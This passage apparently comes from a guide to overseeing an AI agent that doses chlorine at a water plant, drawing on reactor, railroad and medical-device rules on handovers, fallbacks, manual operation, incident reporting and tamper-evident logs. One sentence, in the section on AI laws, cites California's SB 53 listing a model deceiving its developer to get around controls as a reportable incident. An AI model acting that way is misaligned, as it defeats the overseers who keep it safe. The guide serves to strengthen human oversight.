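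Experiments on automated driving suggest how to estimate the time a handover requires. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take back control in a simulator without any emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so an average would have been a poor basis for a design. Drivers may also hold the wheel before they are fully in control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A water plant changes far more slowly than a car, but its operators also vary, and they can press "accept" without understanding what the river is doing.

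Automation often stops working just when the situation is hardest. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected without advance warning. The pilots had to work out what had failed while flying by hand at high altitude. They never recovered from the stall that followed, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

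The advance warning that Appendix E requires is only the first part of a good handover. The water plant should specify four things:

1. **The warning** comes when conditions approach the agent's limits, and tells the operator how much time is left.
2. **The first screen** shows the present dose, the measured residual, what has failed and what the equipment is doing about it.
3. **Acceptance** is a deliberate action. Until the operator accepts, the automatic fallback stays in control, and the screen always shows who or what is setting the dose.
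4. **No response** in time brings the plant to a safe state without the operator.

### Failure modes for the water plant

When the agent fails, the obvious choices are to stop the pumps or freeze the chlorine dose. If the plant stops supplying water, the city's tanks run dry in twelve hours. If only the chlorine pump stops, untreated water flows toward the city until the cutoff closes the outlet.

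Freezing the dose is safer for a while, but a simple controller should still adjust the pump to the flow. If the flow falls from 10 million gallons a day to 5 million at night and the pump keeps feeding chlorine at the same rate, a dose of 2 milligrams per liter doubles to 4. The controller should also return to the dose that an operator last confirmed by testing a sample, because the agent's final dose may have been wrong.

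Even a steady dose is wrong once the river changes. In the earlier storm example, the agent correctly proposed 3.5 milligrams of chlorine per liter to leave a residual of 0.8, so the dirty water was using up 2.7. A dose frozen at 2.0 would leave no chlorine, because the water would use up all of it.

The independent cutoff should close the contact tank's outlet as well as stop the chlorine pump, because stopping the pump will not remove water that is already overdosed. Water takes about an hour to pass through the tank. If the cutoff's sensor is at the far end, the tank may hold more than 400,000 gallons of overdosed water before the sensor detects any of it.

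| Failure | Automatic response | How long it is safe | Operator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes or loses contact for a minute | The simple controller takes over | Until the river changes | Test a sample, then set doses by hand |
| The agent's sensors disagree | The simple controller takes over; the agent can only make proposals | Until the river changes | Find the faulty sensor |
| Too much chlorine | The cutoff stops the chlorine pump and closes the outlet | Twelve hours with full tanks | Deal with the overdosed water and restart |
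| Too little chlorine | The cutoff closes the outlet | Twelve hours with full tanks | Restore treatment |
| The cutoff loses power or its sensor signal | A spring closes the outlet valve | Twelve hours with full tanks | Repair the cutoff |
| The agent works normally but misjudges the dose | None at first; the limits on each change and the cutoff reduce the harm | Depends on the error | Compare the dose with the residual |

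The spring will sometimes close the valve unnecessarily, for example because of a loose wire. That is usually acceptable with twelve hours of water in reserve. It would not be acceptable during a large fire with the tanks nearly empty, when losing pressure could be worse than supplying poorly disinfected water and telling the public to boil it. The owners should decide in advance who may reopen the outlet and how low the tanks must be first.

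In the storm, the handover may not leave enough time to raise the dose. Suppose a meter upstream detects muddy water 90 minutes before it reaches the plant, and the water is outside the range of the agent's tests. The operator may need 5 minutes to get back to the screen, 10 to understand the situation, 15 to test a sample and 5 to decide. Raising the dose from 2.0 to 3.5 at the normal limit of 0.2 every ten minutes takes another 75. The total is 110 minutes, 20 more than are available. If the owners allow 0.4 every ten minutes for increases that an operator has approved, the rise takes about 38 minutes and the total falls to 73.

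That leaves 17 minutes to spare, which a phone call could use up. So if the dose is still too low when the muddy water arrives, a simple device outside the agent should stop the intake pumps and alert the on-call engineer. The city can then draw on its tanks, so nobody has to treat the muddy water in a hurry.

Control also has to return safely to the system after a fault. Appendix C lets a system restart itself after a brief fault if that is safe, but designers must consider how often it will try to restart. An agent that crashes and recovers six times in an hour could leave the operator unsure whether they or the agent is setting the dose. After any restart, the plant's agent should only make proposals until the operator has tested a sample and returned control to it. After a second restart in the same hour, it should stay off until an engineer has found the cause.

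## Plan for running without the automation

An engineer may need days to find out why the agent keeps crashing, and the city needs water the whole time. The simple controller and the independent cutoff make the water plant fail safely, which covers the first minutes. Resilience is the ability to keep serving people for the hours or days until normal operation returns. A plant that failed safely would still not be resilient if its tanks ran dry before then.

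American law demands the most resilience from reactors, because their fuel needs cooling no matter what has failed.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, reactor companies wrote a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident. Operators had to diagnose the accident before they could choose a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. The NRC made companies rewrite these procedures. Its *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, a December 1982 letter to the companies, covers the rewriting and a new display of the plant's main safety readings.

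The newer procedures start from symptoms. Operators check a short list of safety functions in order of importance. For example, they check whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether water is cooling the core. If a function is failing, they follow the steps for restoring it and look for the cause later.

This suits AI-assisted operation well, because it may take weeks to explain why an agent chose a bad dose. Federal rules let a plant that treats river water send out water with less than 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per liter for no more than four hours. The water plant's procedure could say that whenever chlorine falls below that level, the operator confirms that the outlet is closed, switches the agent off and starts the standby chlorine pump. The operator doesn't need to know first whether the agent, a sensor or the first pump is at fault.

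*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, concluded that it could work in theory but raised the concern that different accidents can produce the same symptoms. At the water plant, a low residual usually means too little chlorine, but it can also mean that ammonia from farm runoff has reached the river. Chlorine reacts with ammonia, and over a certain range adding more chlorine lowers the residual further. The procedure should therefore tell the operator to stop and test for ammonia if the residual hasn't risen an hour after a dose increase.

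### Reactors without power

A station blackout is the loss of both the grid and a reactor's own emergency generators. The NRC has had a rule on it since 1988. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss of all alternating current power* (text of July 20, 2026), each water-cooled plant must be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and recover from it. Four factors determine the time:

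- how much backup there is among the emergency power sources
- how reliable those sources are
- how often the plant is likely to lose the grid
- how long the grid will probably take to return

The company has to show by analysis that its batteries and other equipment can keep the core cooled for that long. It can skip the analysis if tests show that another power source will be available within ten minutes.

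The water plant's owners could estimate how long they need to manage without the agent in much the same way, from how reliable their fallbacks are and how long their supplier takes to fix a fault. The method's weakness is that it relies on ordinary experience. American nuclear plants typically planned for four or eight hours, but the damaged reactors at Fukushima went without the grid for more than a week.

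The NRC responded with an order in March 2012, which it turned into a general rule in 2019. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (text of July 10, 2026) requires companies to assume that a plant has lost all alternating current and normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries its heat away. Their strategies must work across the whole site and keep the fuel cool "indefinitely", with outside help. The equipment must have enough capacity and reasonable protection from floods and earthquakes as large as those the plant was designed for. In 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had petitioned for equipment, procedures and training to last 72 hours, a shorter period than the rule requires.

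If the batteries fail too, workers following the NRC's guidance go to the steam-driven pumps, run them by hand and read instruments with portable meters. The water plant's owners should make a similar plan that assumes the agent and the control network are both down, without first working out what could cause that.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2015 proposal would also have required drills, adequate staffing, communications and a defined chain of command, but the final version has none of these requirements. The agency's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) explains that it can generally impose new requirements on existing plants only if adequate protection requires them, or if they would make the plants substantially safer at a justified cost. The agency decided that its 2012 order already provided adequate protection, and that rules on staffing and communications might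 discourage strategies that didn't need them.

That point is fair for staffing, since a reactor that cools itself needs few people. It is less convincing for drills, which remain in guidance at eight-year intervals, so someone could hold a six-year operator's license for its full term without taking part in one. In its own guidance on large fires and explosions, the industry also says that command and control "can be a key factor to mitigation success".

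Every company operating a reactor timed the urgent actions and compared the results with the time available according to an analysis, which was more useful than an occasional drill. They timed the actions either on a simulator or by having workers walk through them in the plant.

### Emergency exercises and the July 2026 proposal

Appendix E to Part 50 requires reactor companies to hold an exercise every two years to rehearse their plans for protecting the public. State and local authorities take part. The NRC evaluates the company's performance, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the response outside the site.

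In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to change much of this, and it took comments until August 31. The proposal would let any reactor use the performance-based planning rules that the agency adopted in 2023 for small and non-water-cooled designs. Officials now prepare for prompt evacuation or sheltering within about 10 miles of a large reactor. Under the proposal, this zone would generally extend between 2 and 10 miles, but it could end at the site boundary for reactors that produce less than 300 megawatts of heat.

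The NRC argues that later research has shown that the 1978 analysis behind the 10-mile zone was too cautious. It also points out that evacuation can do harm, which is a good reason not to move people unnecessarily. Plans would still have to describe how to protect people beyond the zone, though officials there would presumably get less practice.

Two smaller changes are more relevant to the water plant. People with no direct responsibility for a reactor's emergency program must now review all of it. The NRC would drop this requirement because its own inspections check the same things. The water plant has no such inspectors, so it should have an outsider review its plan.

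The proposal would also remove the rule that a new plant's first exercise must take place within the two years before it gets its license or loads fuel. The NRC says the deadline can make a company repeat an exercise just because construction is late. But after a four-year delay, some of the people who took part may have left.

### Full-scale simulations on railroads

A passenger train can usually stop, so the railroad mostly has to prepare to get people off safely. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Passenger Train Emergency Preparedness* has required emergency plans since 1998. When a passenger train runs on another company's track, the two railroads must adopt a single plan. A 2014 amendment added training and tests for employees who deal with first responders.

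Part 239 requires intercity and larger commuter railroads to hold a full-scale simulation every year, and smaller commuter railroads to hold one every two years. A discussion around a table doesn't count, which makes sense because it won't reveal, for example, that a radio doesn't work in a tunnel. A real emergency doesn't count either, although the Code of Federal Regulations' *Passenger train emergency simulations* lets a railroad reschedule a simulation after a major emergency.

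Railroads must then hold a debriefing and keep a record of it for two calendar years after the year of the event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Debriefing and critique* requires the record to include the dates, the places and the names of those who attended. It doesn't require an account of what went wrong, although the next crew would want that information most.

Part 270 is broader and requires certain passenger railroads to run a system safety program that evaluates hazards across their systems and manages the risks. A railroad could include the loss of an AI dispatching aid among those hazards. The July 2025 changes to both parts were administrative.

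Neither part requires a railroad to keep trains running without its automation. The closest thing is an old practice in the FRA's radio rules, in which a dispatcher can authorize a train movement by voice and a crew member writes the order down and reads it back. This takes longer than a signal, but it works when the computers are down, and reading the order back gives the dispatcher a chance to catch a mistake.

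### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals are largely responsible for preparing for medical device outages. Since 2023, federal law has required the makers of new internet-capable devices to plan for finding and fixing security flaws, supply patches and list the software in each device. These requirements make an outage less likely, but they don't include instructions for nurses to follow during one.

Hospitals write downtime procedures for computer outages, with printed medication lists, paper order forms and people to carry laboratory results from floor to floor. Federal health privacy rules require a plan for operating in an emergency while protecting electronic records. Medicare's 2016 emergency preparedness rule requires hospitals to test their emergency plans twice a year but lets them decide how much of that testing concerns computers.

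In *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined how well such procedures work. Among about 80,000 patient safety reports, they found 76 that involved a records outage. In 35 of these, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or did not have one. Only 21 described a procedure that staff carried out successfully. The true success rate is probably higher, because people rarely report an outage that went smoothly. Almost half of the 76 reports concerned laboratory orders and results, which suggests that paper fails most often when information has to travel between departments.

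### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that day that the effects varied between hospitals.

Jeffrey Tully and colleagues measured the disruptions to hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), using scans of their internet-facing services. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 percent) had a disruption. The researchers counted 1,098 failed services, 239 of which directly supported patient care. About 58 percent of the services were back within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than 48.

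A scan from outside can't detect failures on a hospital's internal network or show whether a patient was harmed. CrowdStrike also objected that the researchers had not verified which of the hospitals used its software. Still, the timing makes the outage a likely cause of most of the disruptions.

Based on the distribution of repair times, the water plant's tanks would outlast more than half of such outages. The owners would still need a manual plan for the longer ones, which leave a city without water. A 72-hour plan would cover many of these.

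The outage also showed that one bad update can disable thousands of organizations at once. A plant that relies on borrowing operators from the next city should check whether that city uses the same agent.

### Running the water plant by hand for 72 hours

A 2018 federal law, America's Water Infrastructure Act, requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their automated systems and keep an emergency response plan, but it doesn't specify how many people are needed to run a plant by hand. The owners can estimate that number from the work that must be done by hand each hour. The times below are illustrative, and the plant should replace them with times from its own walk-throughs.

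| Minutes of work per hour | Agent off, simple controller working | Everything by hand | By hand in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the chlorine residual | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Test how muddy the river is | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Calculate and set the dose | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Inspect pumps, filters and tanks | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep the log and answer the phone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 39 | 63 | 96 |
| Operators per shift | 1 | 2 | 3 |
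| Operators for 72 hours | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The number per shift assumes that each person works 45 minutes of every hour, which leaves time to eat and to deal with surprises. With 12-hour shifts, each operator works three of the six shifts. Four operators could continue for six days before they reached the NRC's limit of 72 hours in any seven days. The plant also needs engineers or technicians to repair the automation, because operators can't repair it while they are testing samples.

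Some of the plant's eight operators will be ill, away or out of reach. If each has a 70 percent chance of being available, the chance of finding at least four is about 94 percent, but the chance of finding at least six is only 55 percent. Both chances are probably lower in a storm, since flooded roads would keep several people at home at once. The owners should therefore arrange help from another plant in advance and have those operators practice on site.

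The plan needs a clear trigger, because people tend to wait for a computer to come back. The plan could start when the agent has been down for 30 minutes, or sooner if the operator doubts the agent's doses. The operator on shift should be able to switch the agent off without calling anyone. Managers should promise in writing not to punish an unnecessary shutdown, since the result is that a few people lose a night's sleep. The operator on shift stays in charge until a named supervisor arrives, and the log records the time of the handover.

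A printed binder should hold the procedures, phone numbers, blank log sheets and a table of pump settings for each flow and dose, so that nobody has to calculate settings in the middle of the night. A copy on the plant's server could be unavailable if the server fails. Three days of operation take about 500 pounds of chlorine at the usual dose of 2 milligrams per liter, and about 876 pounds at the storm dose of 3.5. Testing the residual every 15 minutes during a three-day storm would use 288 test kits.

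The plant should run by hand for 12 hours once a year, with a shift change in the middle. Operators already practice setting doses alone every quarter, but this drill would test whether one crew can take over from another using only a paper log. The plant should also phone all eight operators one night without warning and count how many could come in, to replace the guess of 70 percent with a measurement.

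The plan should also cover the return to normal. After three days off, the agent has a gap in its data, so someone has to enter the handwritten readings. If an update caused the failure, the plant should go back to the previous version. The plant should then repeat its original shadow run for 24 hours, to cover a full daily cycle of demand, with an engineer comparing the doses. After that, the agent can propose changes for approval, and later make small changes on its own. A rested day crew should decide whether to bring it back, because operators at the end of a third 12-hour night will readily believe that it works.

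## Record what happened and report what went wrong

Someone has to find out why the agent failed before the day crew brings it back. After three days of manual operation, nobody will remember every reading from the first night, so the water plant needs records made at the time. Together, railroads, reactors and medical devices rely on four kinds of records.

| Record | Who writes it | What triggers it | Deadline | Who reads it |
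|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Designers, then the company that runs the system | A hazard that someone foresees or encounters | Before the system starts, then as hazards appear | Engineers and the agency |
| Event recorder | A machine | Normal operation | Continuous | Investigators |
| Mandatory incident report | The company | Harm, or an event on the agency's list | From an hour to about two months | The agency, and often the public |
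| Confidential report of a near miss | The worker | The worker's own decision | Set by each program | An outside body, then a review team |

### The hazard log

In *Appendix F to Part 229* of the Code of Federal Regulations (text of August 2026), the FRA recommends a hazard log for electronic locomotive controls. The log describes every safety-relevant hazard over the product's life and sets a limit on how often each may occur. A single occurrence of an unforeseen hazard exceeds the limit. Designers should also record their assumptions about human performance, equipment failures and software defects. Part 236 requires a hazard log for computer-based train control. A railroad that finds hazards occurring more often than the log allows must tell the FRA in writing within 15 days.

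Suppose the water plant's log assumes that a sensor will become fouled twice a year, and it happens five times in the first year. If the true rate were two, the chance of five or more would be

1 − *e*⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4!) ≈ 5 percent

The assumption is therefore probably wrong, and the owners should recheck whatever depends on it, such as the estimate of how many bad proposals operators will see. If they had not written down a number in advance, each fouled sensor would look like ordinary bad luck.

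### Event recorders

An event recorder is a protected device that stores a record of what a machine and its operator did. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Railroad Locomotive Safety Standards*, as amended through June 2005, requires one in the lead locomotive of any train that goes faster than 30 mph. The recorder keeps the latest 48 hours of data, including speed, throttle position and braking.

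Newer locomotives must record more types of data and store them in a crash-resistant memory. The recorder must show whether the engineer or an onboard computer applied the brakes. It must also store the safety-critical train control information sent to the engineer's display, including the maximum speed and the text of mandatory orders. Investigators can then work out what the computer did and what the engineer could have known, the two things most often disputed after an accident involving an AI agent.

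After a reportable accident, the railroad must preserve the data for a year. It can analyze a copy but has to keep the original untouched. Anyone who willfully disables a recorder faces a civil penalty and can lose the right to do safety-sensitive work.

Passenger railroads must add cameras to their locomotives by October 12, 2027, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Locomotive image and audio recording devices* (text of July 17, 2026). One camera must face the track and another must cover the crew, instruments and controls, and the system must keep at least 12 hours of images. Railroads may use the images to investigate rule violations as well as accidents. In the National Transportation Safety Board's *FRA's Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticized the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for leaving audio recording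 and freight trains out of the requirements.

A recording of the screen would be more useful than video of the water plant's operator. The video could show the operator looking at the display, but not whether the chlorine residual was on it.

### Reports that companies must make

The agencies' deadlines for incident reports differ widely. The table gives the main ones.

| | Railroads (Part 225) | Reactors (Sections 50.72 and 50.73) | Medical devices (Part 803) |
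|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The railroad | The company operating the reactor | Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals |
| Main triggers | Deaths, most injuries that need more than first aid, collisions at road crossings, and damage above a yearly threshold ($12,000 in 2024) | Emergencies, unplanned shutdowns, and conditions that could have disabled a safety function | Deaths, serious injuries, and, for manufacturers and importers, malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again |
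| Urgent report | Immediately by phone for certain deaths and serious accidents | Within 1 hour of declaring an emergency; within 4 or 8 hours for most other listed events | Within 5 work days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm |
| Ordinary report | Within 30 days after the end of the month | Within 60 days of discovery | Within 30 days for manufacturers and 10 work days for hospitals |

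The NRC's two stages suit AI-assisted operation well. The phone call gives the agency enough facts to respond, and the written report explains the cause, including the circumstances of any human error. The water plant could tell the state about a bad dose the same day and explain the cause later. The NRC also hears about failed protection before anyone is hurt, while the FRA mostly requires reports only after injury or damage.

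The nuclear industry's trade association petitioned the NRC in 2018 to stop requiring phone reports of non-emergency events. The NRC's list of rules under revision includes a proposal that affects Part 50 (which contains both reporting sections) and Part 21 (under which suppliers report defects). The list gives only the parts affected, so companies should check the final text for changes to these deadlines.

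The Federal Railroad Administration's *Miscellaneous Amendments to FRA's Accident Reporting Regulations* (2026) is one of two railroad rules that were published on August 31, 2026 and took effect 30 days later. It gives railroads 15 calendar days, instead of seven working days, to write their internal record of an injury or accident. Three labor organizations objected that records are more accurate when railroads write them promptly. One of them, SMART-TD, added that memories would fade and that railroads would have longer to pressure injured workers into silence. The agency replied that the period begins only once the railroad knows of the injury, and that the extra week helps the railroad obtain medical records and cost estimates.

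The water plant's operator should write or dictate an account before going home, while the memory of a confusing screen is still fresh. A manager can add the repair costs a week later.

The second rule, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Retiring Form FRA F 6180.107 and Form FRA F 6180.150* (2026), sets a three-year retention period for most accident records. This adds a year for records that attribute an accident to an employee's error and removes two years for injury records.

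A railroad that blames an employee in an accident report must notify that person, who can file a statement in reply. People who work with AI agents would benefit from the same right, because their employer may not know how the screen looked at the time. Federal law keeps these railroad reports out of lawsuits for damages, so railroads can be more candid in them, but injured people have to prove their case with other evidence.

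Incident reports alone can't show how often something fails, because they leave out the times it worked. For positive train control (PTC), quarterly performance reports partly fill this gap, since railroads must file them whether or not anyone was hurt. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed a duplicate twice-yearly report but kept the quarterly one, which Congress requires.

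### What the FDA's database misses

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of device reports. A 1986 study by Congress's General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1 percent of their device problems to the FDA and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Hospital reporting was voluntary then, so the figure is not an estimate of today's rate.

Manufacturers often miss their deadline too. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Alexander Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined more than four million reports from late 2019 through 2022. About 71 percent arrived within 30 days and 9 percent took more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

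Errors by AI devices are also hard to report because they often don't look like malfunctions. Software can run normally and still overlook a tumor on a scan. The doctor may learn of the tumor a year later without connecting it to the software, in which case nobody has a reason to file a report. Even someone who suspects the software has to choose from problem codes written mainly for equipment that breaks, leaks or displays the wrong number.

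In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices, and a handful of the devices accounted for nearly all the reports. They argue that the FDA's categories don't fit some problems well, such as a model becoming less accurate because the patients or equipment changed. The lack of reports on the other devices could mean that they are safe or that nobody recognized their errors.

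The free text in a report doesn't always show whether the AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that about a quarter possibly involved the AI, and could not tell for another third.

In a February 2026 investigation, Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery to which its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the three years before the change and at least 100 afterward. The increase may reflect faults in the AI, wider use or more diligent reporting. The company that now owns the product denied that there was credible evidence of a causal link. A record of the software version and its output in each operation would have made it much easier to determine whether the AI was at fault.

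### Protection for people who report near misses

NASA's *Restricted Speed* (2025), a newsletter of the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), describes an engineer whose train ran into the back of another in the rain, at restricted speed, with no passengers aboard and no visible damage. An event recorder would have shown the speed and the late braking. The engineer also reported what a recorder would have missed, that they were doing paperwork near the end of a very long shift and that the other train was normally behind theirs.

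The FRA pays for C3RS, which began as a pilot in 2007, and NASA runs it. A NASA analyst reads each report, may phone the worker for details, and removes anything that identifies the worker. NASA sends the worker back an identification strip as proof of the report. As NASA's *Report Processing* explains, a summary without names then goes to a peer review team, which can recommend a remedy. The team includes the FRA, the railroad and usually the workers' unions.

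Transportation staff, such as train crews, sent 92 percent of the 4,282 reports NASA received in 2024. The engineering and mechanical departments together sent 335. This is a weakness if the same pattern holds at other kinds of plant, because maintenance mistakes can disable a protective device without anyone noticing, as in the Metro collision.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), published on April 28, made the protection part of the certification rules, so railroads no longer need individual waivers. A railroad may not suspend or revoke a worker's certificate over a violation the worker reported if NASA and the review team both accept the report. If the railroad has already started proceedings, it must pause them while the worker produces the strip.

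Protection doesn't cover events that involve:

- death, injury, illness or medical treatment
- damage above the threshold for accident reports
- a collision at a road crossing
- a release of hazardous material
- a willful violation, including prohibited use of alcohol or drugs
- a substance abuse disorder
- sabotage or another crime
- prohibited use of a personal electronic device

Protection raises reporting because it makes reporting safer than staying silent. Suppose an engineer briefly passes a stop signal and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will find out. Reporting it without protection turns a 5 percent risk of losing the certificate into a near certainty, while reporting it with protection removes the risk.

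Denmark's experience fits this reasoning. In 2001 it passed a law protecting air traffic controllers and pilots who reported incidents. According to Peter Nørbjerg's 2003 account, reports to the air traffic control service rose from 15 to 980 within a year. But the law also allowed fines for failing to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. At one early C3RS site, derailments caused by human factors fell 41 percent and certificate revocations fell 31 percent. The drop in derailments is better evidence that the program improved safety, though other changes at the site could have contributed. Revocations would tend to fall even if safety didn't improve, because the program forbids some of them.

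Protecting people who report mistakes lets them escape discipline for ones that could have killed someone. A railroad can't revoke a certificate over a protected lapse, and a review team that sees no names may not realize that one engineer has reported the same lapse three times. Protection also depends partly on luck, since the same mistake is protected if the train stops in time but not if it injures someone. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for near misses, because the railroad would seldom have heard about them otherwise.

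Four labor organizations objected that the FRA and a railroad can set up a program without a union's signature, which they said would reduce workers' trust. The FRA answered that requiring a signature could exclude workers who have no union, and that programs without union signatures already operate. That doesn't show that workers report as freely under those programs as under ones a union has signed.

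One problem with copying C3RS at the water plant is that it has only eight operators. Removing names from reports would not hide who was involved, because everyone knows who was on shift at 3 a.m. Small railroads can join C3RS through the Short Line Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose representatives sit on the review team with those from the FRA. Several cities could similarly share one program, run by someone outside all of them.

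The agent's log could also undermine protection for people who report events. C3RS agreements don't protect events that a manager or an FRA inspector sees as they happen. If the plant counted its automatic log as a manager's observation, no event would qualify for protection. Its policy should say that only a person watching at the time counts as an observer, and that managers may not search the log for someone to discipline after a protected report.

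The plant also needs a deadline for reports. NASA's *UAS Safety* describes the aviation equivalent of C3RS, which protects people only if they report within 10 days of the event or of learning about it. Ten days would be reasonable for the water plant too, provided that operators tell the supervisor about anything urgent at once.

### What AI laws require

Europe regulates the systems that people use at work, while the California and New York laws cover developers of the most powerful models.

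| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | December 2, 2027, in practice, for listed high-risk uses such as water supply | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | The system's provider | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after learning of a serious incident | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
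| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

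Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organization that uses the system. That organization must also tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. Article 73 then requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

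Article 12 specifies in detail what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For other systems, it gives only the purposes logs should serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. A water plant's supplier could therefore argue that a log complied even if it left out what the operator saw. Keeping logs for six months is also not enough for a plant that wants to compare this spring's storms with last spring's.

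SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The critical safety incidents they must report include injury from a loss of control of such a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the water plant's agent simply misjudged a dose and made 20 people ill, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Federal drinking water rules would require the plant to tell the state by the end of the next business day if chlorine in the water leaving the plant fell below 0.2 milligrams per liter. The notice would not have to mention an AI agent, so officials in two states could deal with the same fault without knowing that it was the same.

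Until a law fills that gap, buyers can fill it by contract. The contract should require the supplier to tell every customer within 24 hours of learning about a dangerous fault at any plant that uses the same version.

### A log for the water plant's agent

The entry below is for the night when a fouled sensor leads the agent to propose too much chlorine.

| Field | What the plant stores | Example |
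|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and its instructions | Version 4.2, instructions of March 3 |
| Inputs | Every reading the agent received, with the status of each sensor | Muddiness rising for two hours; flow 10 million gallons a day; residual 0.8 mg/L |
| Proposal | The dose, the explanation and any stated confidence | 3.5 mg/L, "storm runoff" |
| What the operator saw | An image of the screen at each step, with any alarms | Residual first; explanation from 2:16 a.m. |
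| Decision time | When the proposal appeared, when the operator opened it and when they decided | 2:14, 2:15 and 2:24 |
| Action | The operator's own dose, their choice, and the dose measured at the pump | Entered 2.0, kept 2.0; pump meter reads 2.0 |
| Measured result | The residual once the treated water has crossed the contact tank, and any hand tests | 0.8 at 3:24; river sample clear |

The plant has to save the inputs and the proposal because it may not be able to reproduce them. Some models give different answers to the same question, and the supplier may have retired the version the plant used by the time an investigator tries to rerun it. The supplier should also give each update a new version number, or the plant could attribute an error to the wrong version.

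The delay before the measured result depends on the flow. At 5 million gallons a day, water takes two hours to cross the tank instead of one. A recorder that always waited an hour would match many night-time doses with results from the wrong water.

Decision times can reveal problems that approvals alone do not. If operators take ten seconds to decide on proposals that used to take ten minutes, they have probably stopped checking. Managers should look at the pattern across all operators and avoid setting a minimum time, since an operator can meet it by waiting before pressing the button.

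A separate recorder should write the log, with no way for the agent to edit it. To make tampering visible, the recorder can attach to each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing one old entry changes every hash after it. If the recorder sends the latest hash to the state's drinking water office each night, nobody at the plant can rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hash the office holds. The method can't show that an entry was true, because the recorder will also store a wrong reading from a fouled sensor.

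The records are small enough to keep in full. If the agent adjusts the dose every minute and each entry takes 10 kilobytes, a year's entries take about 5 gigabytes. Five larger proposals a shift, each stored with a megabyte of screen images, add about another 5 gigabytes a year. Ten years of records would fit on one inexpensive drive, and the plant could keep a second copy elsewhere.

The owners also need a rule for when the recorder breaks. A locomotive with a failed event recorder can lead a train only until its next daily inspection. At the end of the shift in which the recorder fails, the water plant's agent should likewise lose its authority to change doses and go back to proposing changes, with the operator writing down each proposal on paper.

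## Weigh what the rules cost against what they prevent

The water plant now has an independent cutoff, a simulator, scheduled manual practice and a log that is hard to falsify. The city council that pays for them will ask how much harm they prevent. Railroads, reactors and medical devices have had similar rules for decades, but the evidence on this question is weaker than that long history suggests.

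### Twenty dollars for each dollar of safety

The best-documented estimate is for positive train control (PTC). For its 2010 PTC rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) compared 20 years of costs and safety benefits at two discount rates, the percentages by which a dollar loses value for each year into the future.

| Over 20 years | Discounted at 7% | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $9.55 billion | $13.21 billion |
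| Part of the cost that is maintenance | $5.48 billion | $8.41 billion |
| Total safety benefit | $440 million | $674 million |
| Part of the benefit from preventing deaths | $176 million | $269 million |
| Cost per dollar of benefit | $21.70 | $19.60 |

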